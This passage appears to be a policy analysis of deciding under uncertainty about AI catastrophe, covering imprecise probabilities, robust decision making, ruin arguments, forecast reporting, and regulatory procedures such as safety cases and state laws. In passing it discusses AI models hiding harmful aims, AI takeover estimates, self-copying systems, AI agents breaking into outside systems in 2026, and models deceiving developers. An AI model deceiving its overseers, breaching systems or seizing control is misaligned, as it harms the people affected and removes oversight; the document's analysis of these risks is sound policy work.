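The last rule in the table uses an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of a single number. The government believes only that the probability of harm is between 0.38% and 3%, and it compares the policies by their highest expected cost within that range. This is much less extreme than maximin, since it doesn't treat harm as certain. But only the top of the range affects the result here. A government with a range of 0.0001% to 3% would make the same choice, even if nearly all of its evidence pointed to the lower end.

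The best-known case for holding a range comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many reasonable people deliberately make choices that fit no single probability. In his example, one urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and another holds 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Ellsberg expected most people to have no preference between the colours but to prefer the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. If they were following probabilities, they would have to think that red and black were each less than 50% likely in the first urn, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100%. A range explains the choice, because someone who thinks the first urn is between 40% and 60% red can expect as little as $40 from a bet on either colour, compared with $50 from the second urn.

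Not everyone accepts that this supports using ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a rival explanation, that people avoid the first urn because in real life someone who offers a bet on unknown odds often has an advantage. It also cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than usually thought. Even so, Ellsberg's case shows that people can prefer known odds without making an arithmetic mistake.

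A more modest use of a range is to reject a policy only if some other policy does better at every probability in the range. This eliminates the ban but leaves the government undecided between the other two, since having no rule is better at 0.38% and staged controls are better at 3%. The fixed cost of staged controls would have to fall from 10 to below 2.7 for them to be better across the whole range. Defenders of imprecise probabilities accept such indecision as an honest result of poor evidence, but an official with a deadline needs some further reason to choose one of the two policies.

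Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that the problem goes deeper than indecision. Suppose you give rain tomorrow a probability between 10% and 80%. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. But bet A's expected value could be as low as −$5 and bet B's as low as −$7.50, so a cautious person who judges each bet by itself will refuse both. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. He considers evaluating each bet at the midpoint of the range, here 45%, which would lead this person to accept both. But people use a range because their evidence doesn't justify an exact number, and the midpoint rule makes them bet as if it did.

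In reply, Chandler argues that Elga hasn't adequately supported the principle behind his argument, and that at least one kind of imprecise probability satisfies a slightly weaker version. A cautious person can also avoid the mistake by thinking ahead. She can accept bet A because she knows she will then take bet B, which turns her risky position into a certain $5. Governments should likewise evaluate related policies together, because two precautions may each look like a bad bet alone and still be worth having as a pair.

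Imprecise probabilities can also make people refuse free information. In a case devised by the philosopher Roger White, somebody knows whether a claim is true, but you know nothing about it. He writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then tosses it. Before you look, the chance of heads is 50%. You then see the claim, so the coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. If your probability for the claim ranges from 0% to 100%, your probability for heads now does too.

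Suppose a cautious person can pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin has landed heads. Before looking, she expects to gain $10. After looking, she will refuse the ticket, because her expected result could be as low as a $40 loss. Seeing the denial would have had the same effect, so she would rather not look at all. This can't happen with precise probabilities, because free information then never makes the expected result worse, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bradley and Steele think part of Good's result can be preserved when probabilities are ranges. In practice, she can avoid the problem by committing to the purchase before looking. An agency could decide how it will respond to each possible test result before it runs the test.

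A range that is too wide can also prevent you from learning. If you start by putting the chance that an AI model has hidden aims anywhere from 0% to 100%, ordinary evidence can never narrow the range, because it can't change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. If you start at 1% to 99%, evidence that is 100 times as likely when the model has hidden aims as when it doesn't raises the bottom of the range to about 50%.

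### Testing policies against many futures

Engineers and planners call a problem deeply uncertain when they can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, or when they don't know what to list. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines methods for such problems, in particular robust decision making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed around 2000. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the aim of RDM as improving decisions rather than predictions.

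RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the method as a cycle of four steps. Participants first agree on their goals, options and what they don't know. Analysts then run a computer model many times to see how each option performs in a wide range of futures. Next, they search the results for the conditions that make an option fail. Finally, they compare the trade-offs, and the participants either choose an option or revise the options and start again.

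In an early application, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. They used a search program to pick 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent the plausible futures. They identified the five assumptions that mattered most and measured each policy's regret as these varied. They also mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. They then had the computer search for futures that would contradict this conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

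The invented AI example shows on a small scale what such an exercise can reveal. Suppose the government is unsure how much damage a harmful AI would do and how much of it the controls would prevent. If the controls still cost 10, the break-even probability is 10 divided by the damage they would prevent:

| Damage with no rule | Share that controls prevent | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 1.4% |
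| 10,000 | 71% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |

If the danger is 3%, the controls do better than having no rule in three of the four futures. The exception is the future in which the loss is moderate and the controls prevent little of it. The government could therefore revise the policy by having independent testers try to defeat the controls every six months, and by deciding in advance which results would lead it to tighten or drop them. It would then evaluate the revised policy in the same four futures. The discussion would then be about whether the controls work, which people can at least partly test, instead of whether the danger is 0.38% or 3%, which nobody can test.

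RDM's results are only as reliable as the model that produces them. Robalino and Lempert could discard sets of assumptions that failed to reproduce half a century of data on economic growth and energy use. An analyst who models an AI takeover has no comparable data, so a database of a million runs might contain little more than combinations of her own assumptions. Lempert and colleagues also stress that RDM doesn't determine the best strategy, so someone still has to judge the trade-offs.

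Many people who work on deep uncertainty recommend robust satisficing for that judgment. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. If the government accepts an expected cost of up to 50, staged controls are the most robust choice, because they stay within that limit as long as the probability of danger is no more than about 14%. Having no rule stays within it only up to 5%, and the ban never does.

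However, the result depends on the limit. With a limit of 12, having no rule is acceptable up to a probability of 1.2% and staged controls only up to 0.7%, so having no rule ranks first. With a limit of 250, the ban ranks first because it is acceptable at any probability. Satisficing therefore works best when the limit comes from outside the analysis, such as a reserve fund of fixed size or a dose above which a chemical is poisonous. Officials who choose the limit after seeing the options can set it so that the option they prefer ranks first.

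### Whether the scenarios hide a probability

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the objection that these methods contain hidden probabilities, even though they are meant to avoid using them. An analyst who prefers the policy that works in most futures gives every future equal weight, so the share of futures in which a policy works behaves like a probability. In the table above, counting "three of the four" treats the controls as equally likely to prevent 71% and 10% of the damage. If we add two more futures in which the controls prevent 10%, with damage of 500 and 2,000, then at a 3% danger the controls succeed in only three of six, even though the evidence has not changed.

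This version of the objection doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, because listing a future twice changes neither the worst outcome nor the greatest regret. But the analyst must still decide which futures are plausible enough to include. If she leaves out a future in which the ban starts a war, she has either judged it too unlikely or failed to think of it. Phillips-Robins argues that officials need numbers even to set the threshold for including a danger, because the threshold should differ between dangers. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear plant accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. He thinks officials who have such numbers might as well use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

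That last step requires too much precision. Judging that a danger is more likely than one in 10,000 is much easier than choosing between 0.38% and 3%, and a rule may require only the first judgment. A choice also doesn't reveal a precise probability. A government that minimises expected cost and prefers staged controls to no rule is acting as if the danger were above 1.4%, a tacit probability of the kind Tetlock and colleagues described, but that probability could be 2% or 60%. Ellsberg's example shows that several choices together may not fit any single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the objection may be answerable. The objection at least shows that people who use these rules make judgments about likelihood and should state them, but not that they need a precise number.

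### Reversible choices and ruin

If a government can reverse a policy later, its first choice matters less. Suppose the staged controls run for ten years at a cost of 1 a year, the danger lies mostly in the later years, and after two years the government will know which of the two XPT medians is right. If the right median is 0.38%, the government drops the controls after spending 2 and faces an expected loss of 3.8, for a total of 5.8. If it is 3%, the government keeps the controls, and the total expected cost is 18.7. The average is about 12.3, compared with 14.9 if the government had to keep the controls for all ten years.

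Starting with no rule and adding controls later may be less flexible than starting with a rule and relaxing it. If a developer publishes a model that anyone can download, nobody can recall all the copies. But delay can also do irreversible harm. If a government lifts a ban after five years, it can't help people who died in the meantime because they lacked a medicine that AI would have found. Being able to reverse a decision also helps little if nothing warns people that they should, as when a model hides harmful aims until it can act on them.

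*Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favours rules for particular uses of AI, combined with ways of redressing harm. This approach suits harms that a court or an insurer can repair. If an AI system wrongly rejects loan applications, for example, the bank can compensate the applicants and correct the system. But redress is impossible after a catastrophe that destroys the courts or kills everyone.

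In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that if an action might cause total, irreversible ruin on a global scale, the people proposing it must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would use cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because its accidents are limited in scale and well studied. They apply the stricter rule to genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and cross with wild ones, and nobody could undo the result.

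One of their arguments is that repeating a small risk of ruin eventually makes ruin inevitable. A gamble with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem reasonable once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, and someone who takes it 50,000 times has a 99.3% chance. This is a good reason not to judge each new AI system in isolation. However, ruin is inevitable only if the risk stays high enough. If the chance of ruin starts at one in 10,000 and halves with each generation of technology, the total over all future generations is less than one in 5,000.

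Their other argument is that any nonzero probability of ruin outweighs every finite benefit, because ruin lasts forever and its harm is therefore infinite. The same reasoning counts against a ban on AI if the ban leaves even a tiny chance that somebody builds it secretly, or that humanity dies in a pandemic that AI could have stopped. The ban's expected harm is then infinite too, so the calculation can't rank the options. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that no policy eliminates the possibility of a pandemic, so maximin, as a rule for choosing the policy that rules out the worst case, gives no answer.

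Taleb and colleagues argue that their precautionary principle wouldn't cause paralysis, because most risks don't qualify for it. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic doesn't cause everyone else to be run over, and life on Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, so they treat such variations as having practically no chance of causing ruin. They also reject the argument that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They suggest other ways of feeding people, such as burning less corn as fuel. That answer is fair when a safer route to the same benefit exists, but it doesn't help much when every available choice carries some risk of ruin.

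Even without a probability, people can often judge whether a failure would spread and whether anyone could stop it, and this can still help them choose between actions. Errors by a customer-service chatbot stay with one company, while failures of an AI system able to copy itself onto computers around the world could spread widely and be hard to stop. Taleb and colleagues prefer using barriers to keep failures local rather than adding new interventions, which may create systemic risks of their own. By that reasoning, keeping AI agents out of the controls of power stations would be better than building a second, more powerful AI to police the agents.

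### Cluelessness about distant effects

So far the consequences of each policy have been known, or at least limited to a few possibilities. *Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, considers actions whose consequences are mostly unpredictable, and distinguishes a simple form of the problem from a complex one. In the simple form, helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but refusing to help might do so just as easily. The two possibilities cancel out, so we can decide by the effects we foresee.

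In complex cases, there are reasons on both sides, and they don't mirror each other. Controls on AI in one country might prevent an accident there. They might also let a less careful competitor take the lead, or persuade other countries to do the same. Nobody has grounds for treating these effects as equal and opposite, or for saying which is larger. Suppose the long-term effects could add anything from −100 to +100 to the cost of the staged controls. Even if the government knew that the danger was exactly 3%, the expected cost of the controls would lie between −81 and 119, compared with 30 for having no rule, so it couldn't tell which was better.

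One response is to make a best guess about the long-term effects, calculate the expected value as usual and accept the result. Greaves allows that this may be correct but thinks the problem may be deeper. Another response is to represent the effects by a range and accept that the evidence favours neither policy. Either way, the difficulty is uncertainty about the policy's effects, which a better forecast of AI catastrophe would not remove. Ignoring the distant effects because they are uncertain in practice treats them as cancelling out, and in complex cases that needs an argument.

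A policy may be easier to defend if its good effects don't depend on a long chain of predictions. Training hospital staff to keep working when their computers fail would be useful after an AI-run cyberattack, an ordinary one or a storm. This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because spending the money differently could still have had better distant effects, but at least some of the benefits are visible soon enough to check.

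### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected cost has a different weakness when the possible loss is enormous. If the staged controls still cost 10 and prevent 71% of the damage, but the damage would be a billion instead of 1,000, they are worthwhile at any probability above about one in 71 million. No forecaster can tell one in 71 million from one in 7 billion. Someone can therefore make almost any precaution look worthwhile by imagining a large enough loss.

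Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. Phillips-Robins takes a more realistic case from the judge Richard Posner. Some scientists had suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of producing a "strangelet" that would collapse the Earth into a hyperdense sphere. Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of extinction was $600 trillion. At that figure, spending $600 million to lower the chance of extinction by one in a million breaks even, and many other estimates are far higher.

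Ignoring any probability below some cutoff also leads to trouble. Phillips-Robins compares saving one life for certain with a 99.999% chance of saving a million. The second is clearly better. Lowering the probability slightly again while enormously increasing the number of lives seems better still. After a million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 22,000, and more steps can make it as small as you like. Someone who rejects the final gamble must say at which step a tiny loss of probability outweighed a vast gain in lives, and every answer looks arbitrary.

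The most practical solution is to doubt a claim more as its stakes grow. If the chance that a policy saves N lives is 1/N², a claim of ten lives gives an expected 0.1 lives saved, and a claim of a billion gives a billionth of a life. If the chance falls only as 1/√N, the bigger claim still has the higher expected value. This solution therefore works only if the chance falls faster than the stakes grow, which is the same condition that gives a power law a finite average. Phillips-Robins thinks this condition will often hold, because a claim that one policy would save billions of lives usually suggests an error in the evaluation. He recommends that officials who rely on a tiny probability of a huge loss also give a plausible case for the policy in words.

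The XPT's estimates are not tiny in this sense. A 0.38% chance is about the chance of tossing eight heads in a row, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. But the probability of a danger differs from the probability that a particular project will prevent it. Someone can put the risk of AI catastrophe at 3% and still think a $1 million grant has only a one in a billion chance of averting it. That grant raises Pascal's problem, although the danger doesn't. Before using the size of the catastrophe to justify the grant, the donor should ask what the project would change and how anyone could tell that it had worked.

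## Reporting estimates and acting on them in public policy

A private donor can back a project on a hunch, but a government has to explain its reasons to the people it restricts or taxes. A bare "5%" is a poor explanation, because it looks the same whether it comes from a thousand past cases or from one person's guess. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, therefore separate the probability of a statement from the confidence an analyst has in that probability. They divide confidence into three aspects:

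- Reliability of the evidence is how far the estimate comes from facts about the case, rather than from what the analyst already believed.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely well-informed people could differ.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate could change with the time and money available for further study.

### Two estimates of 5%

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 5.2% of the novices who could use language models completed all three core tasks. Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities for six steps to get about a 5% chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His estimate is nearly equal to the trial's figure, but it rests on judgment rather than measured outcomes.

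| | Novices who complete the tasks | AI takeover by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Four successes among about 77 people | One analyst's judgment of six steps |
| Range | About 1% to 13% (95% confidence interval) | 0.00002% to over 77% among reviewers |
| What could move it | A larger trial with newer models, within a year or so | Probably nothing before a government has to decide |

The trial's interval covers only sampling error. A full report would also mention that people could disagree about how well the tasks represent making a real virus.

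The trial's figure is clearly better on evidence and range but worse on responsiveness, because one more trial could easily double it. A label such as "low confidence" would hide this difference, which matters for deciding when to act. A government that is unsure whether to restrict AI models with extensive biology knowledge has a reason to wait for the next trial, if waiting has few downsides. It has little reason to wait for a better estimate of the risk of AI takeover, because the sceptics and concerned experts expected that even the answers to their best questions would leave their estimates almost as far apart as before.

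Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same scheme in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and find that extinction forecasts do badly on evidence and range. They don't discuss the remaining aspect, which weakens the case for delay but doesn't show what a government should do instead.

Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the point about timing with two decisions by American presidents. In 2007 the head of the CIA told George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence because analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush didn't attack. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, and the agencies could keep watching it. In 2011 Barack Obama heard estimates of 60% and 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The agencies had run out of ways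 to learn more, and bin Laden might leave at any time, so Obama ordered a raid. Obama acted on a less certain judgment than the one Bush was given because he had less to gain by waiting.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use such distinctions by giving 223 national security professionals short invented scenarios. In one, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a compound at 60% or 75%, and described each aspect of their confidence as strong or weak. The probability, the range of opinion and the responsiveness had statistically significant effects on whether the officials supported a rescue. The effect of the evidence's reliability fell just short of statistical significance. As the researchers had predicted, responsiveness had its greatest effect on whether officials wanted to gather more information first. The officials evidently understood the distinctions without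 any training, though real decisions are more complicated than these scenarios.

A report can give an estimate and its uncertainty in a sentence or two. Carlsmith's estimate could be reported this way: "The estimate is about 5%, based on one analyst's judgment of six steps. Reviewers' estimates ran from nearly zero to over 77%, and no planned study is likely to narrow that range much." Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that one can always condense a range of probabilities into a single number. That number is enough for calculating an expected cost, but a report should also give the range so that readers can see that the reviewers disagreed.

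### How much accuracy rounding loses

Officials often avoid giving a number by describing a probability in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy is lost through such vagueness. They replaced each of 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project with the midpoint of a broader range and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Dividing the probability scale into two ranges corresponds to using phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not, and dividing it into three corresponds to stating low, moderate or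 high confidence.

| Ranges | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% | 562% |
| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Seven that US intelligence agencies officially use | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look so extreme partly because their original errors were tiny. If someone forecasts 2% and the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25% raises the error to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. Even on the median question, the superforecasters' loss from rounding to two ranges was 142%.

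The study covers small probabilities only loosely, since the lowest of its seven equal ranges runs from 0% to 14%. Rounding forecasts in that range to the midpoint, about 7%, made the superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average, so they could tell some unlikely events from others. The ordinary forecasters' scores became 3% worse on average but slightly better on the median question, and they improved under the log score. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman commented that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. However, the researchers had to change every 0% to 1% to calculate log scores, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. These results are not evidence that anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 1% for an event this century.

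Small distinctions between probabilities shouldn't be rounded away just because the evidence for them is weak. The lowest range on the official US scale, "remote", covers 1% to 5%, and Friedman and colleagues put forecasts of 0% there too. Both of the XPT's medians for extinction through AI, 0.38% and 3%, would be reported as "remote". An official who read only that word wouldn't know that the experts and superforecasters disagreed, although that difference changed the decision in the example of the three policies.

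### Officials who are too sure

The people who read these estimates have biases of their own. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined". Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

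The officials had some relevant knowledge, because the statements they considered likelier were true more often. Like forecaster C, who said 1% and 99%, they distinguished usefully between statements but gave probabilities that were much too extreme. Friedman found that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every estimate less certain. Spending about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence significantly reduced the bias.

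These were quick answers to a survey, mostly about present facts. Friedman notes that 1,514 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports were too cautious, so careful work may remove the bias or even reverse it. It would also be a mistake to use the survey to correct a forecast of extinction, because raising a 3% risk to 25% or more would mean assuming that extinctions are about as common as true statements in a quiz. The study is better evidence of how an official will handle an AI estimate than of whether the estimate is accurate. Someone who hears a plausible argument that AI is safe, or that it is deadly, will probably become too sure of the conclusion.

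### The argument from legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using extinction forecasts in policy is partly moral. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A reasonable person can reject a probability of extinction from AI because it has no reference class, theory or relevant track record to support it, so the state shouldn't use it to justify a restriction. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download. Such a ban would burden particular companies and users to guard against a speculative danger.

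This argument would hold even if the forecast were right. A jury shouldn't convict someone merely because he belongs to a group in which guilt is common, even if he did commit the crime. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar point about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many scholars think the US government needed reliable evidence of an imminent threat, but it had circumstantial evidence that analysts interpreted in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour.

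Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of AI milestones to prepare for economic disruption. Their argument also doesn't count against restrictions that can be justified in other ways. For example, AI agents broke into outside systems at least eight times in 2026, and a government could cite those break-ins, rather than extinction risk, as its reason for requiring companies to isolate their test environments.

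Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that the critics rely on estimates too. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, and asks by how much. They also recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates", and she asks which range. A commenter on their essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions would raise it. This reply succeeds against their prediction about restrictions, but it is less effective against the argument from legitimacy, because someone can hold that the state needs a justification for interfering with people but not for leaving them alone.

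Hickman also replies that words conceal disagreements that numbers would expose. Philip Tetlock has remarked that experts use phrases like "a distinct possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). President Biden used that phrase about a Russian invasion of Ukraine in January 2022, and nobody could have told from it whether he agreed with the Metaculus forecast at the time, which was 45%.

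Numbers also let readers find mistakes that words such as "negligible" and "worrying" would hide. One of Hickman's examples contains such a mistake. She imagines somebody who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk of extinction to one in 1,000. But a 1% chance of a one in 1,000 risk already adds one in 100,000 to the person's current estimate, which is ten times the stated total. To be consistent, the person could raise the risk to at most one in 10,000.

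Neither reply makes an extinction forecast reliable. Together they give officials a good reason to state their estimates, but the argument from legitimacy is still a good reason not to base a burdensome restriction on such an estimate alone.

### Who has to prove what

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions, which is why their essay covers only the reasons forecasters might overestimate the danger. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive.

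A burden of proof can decide which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, but it can't lower the probability. Anyone who looks for errors in only one direction will end up with a biased estimate, even if they have good political reasons for doing so.

The state may not be the only party imposing something on people, since a company that releases a dangerous model exposes them to a risk they never agreed to. Regulators make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, and Taleb and colleagues would put a much heavier burden of proof on anyone whose action might ruin everyone. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI development is more like publishing a book or selling a drug, so the burden of proof can't decide the matter by itself.

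A sensible compromise is to demand stronger evidence for heavier restrictions. In the example of the three policies, a ban was worth its cost only above a 70% chance of harm, and staged controls above 1.4%. A reporting rule that costs 0.1 billion and prevents 5% of the 1,000 billion in damage would be worth its cost above 0.2%, which is lower than even the superforecasters' median for extinction. This is one way to answer Hickman's question about the range, though the 5% is itself an estimate that needs defending.

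### Procedures that don't ask for a probability

Most institutions that deal with AI risk have avoided the question of how likely a catastrophe is. They rely on procedures that do not require an agreed probability, although each still involves some estimate.

| Procedure | Estimate it requires | Where a hidden estimate enters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold with an if-then commitment | None, only a test result | The choice of threshold and the reliability of the test |
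| Safety case | Usually verbal ratings, for AI | The point at which reviewers accept the argument |
| California and New York laws | An assessment in any form | The words "foreseeable and material" |
| Illinois audit | None | The developer's own thresholds |
| EU code of practice | Probability and severity, as numbers or ratings | The level of risk the company accepts |
| Incident report | None | The definition of an incident |

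An if-then commitment is a promise to apply certain safeguards, or to stop, if a model turns out to have a given capability. Its main advantage is that people who expect the capability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 can accept the same commitment. For example, the framework OpenAI published in April 2025 requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "high" level for biology. A model reaches that level if it gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to make a known biological or chemical threat.

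Setting the threshold for what counts as "meaningful" requires an estimate of how many people would attempt the task, which no test of the model can measure. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10%. On average, that means about 50 more successes if a thousand people try, but only 0.1 more if two people try.

A company must also decide what to do when the test is unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, but applied them because it could no longer rule this out. Ruling it out requires deciding how low the probability must be. A company that applies safeguards unless it is 95% sure that a model is below the threshold is treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards.

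Safeguards take time to build, so a company can't wait for the test result before starting. If they take nine months, it needs to know now which capabilities its models will have in nine months. Forecasters have a track record on questions close to this one. Broad panels tend to guess too low, so a company should correct for that and set its trigger early enough to allow for a surprise.

British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must produce a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear engineers can support theirs with recorded failure rates, while AI companies mostly have ratings in words. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which has much the same form as a safety case, calls severe and unknown misalignment "very unlikely". On the official scale of the US intelligence agencies, that phrase means 5%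 to 20%. Anthropic presumably means a lower probability, but the phrase could easily mislead readers who know the scale.

Verbal ratings also hide how doubts accumulate. "Very likely" means 80% to 95% on the same scale, so if a safety case depends on four independent claims that are each very likely, the chance that all four are true is between 41% and 81%. Reviewers should also rate the argument separately from its conclusion, because a reviewer can accept the conclusion without accepting the whole argument, as METR did when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found much of the argument inadequate.

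### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest AI developers, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as very similar except for the audits in Illinois. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out cyberattacks or certain crimes without human supervision, or evaded control.

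The law specifies the size of the harm in people and dollars but not how likely that harm must be for the risk to count as "material". One company could set the threshold at 1% and another at one in a million. Each large developer also defines its own capability thresholds and publishes summaries of its risk assessments in whatever form it chooses. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York uses the same definition and requires identical frameworks and transparency reports.

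California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could discourage developers from giving numbers, because "low" is harder to prove false than "below 0.1%". Tetlock describes a similar incentive among prominent experts, who can lose status by making an explicit forecast and have little to gain. Lawmakers could counter the incentive for developers to stay vague by stating that a probability with published reasons counts as made in good faith, even if it proves badly wrong.

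From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for an annual independent audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for compliance. The audit can reveal that a company ignores its own framework, but a company could still pass if it set its thresholds far too high and followed them. Wilson Sonsini notes that the law also calls for summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which would make it easy to compare companies and score any forecasts they made.

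The European Union comes closest to asking for a probability. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and companies that sign the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 agree to estimate both. They may give a probability distribution or a rating such as "moderate", and they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They also estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. If regulators kept these estimates and compared them with what happened, they would have a record of their accuracy within a few years.

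Unlike the other procedures, incident reports could provide base rates. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and from 2027 the state must publish anonymised totals every year. However, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and judging that risk again requires an estimate. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, so most of them probably wouldn't have counted. To learn whether AI agents are becoming more dangerous, a state should also collect reports of incidents that did little harm, since there are enough of those to show a trend.
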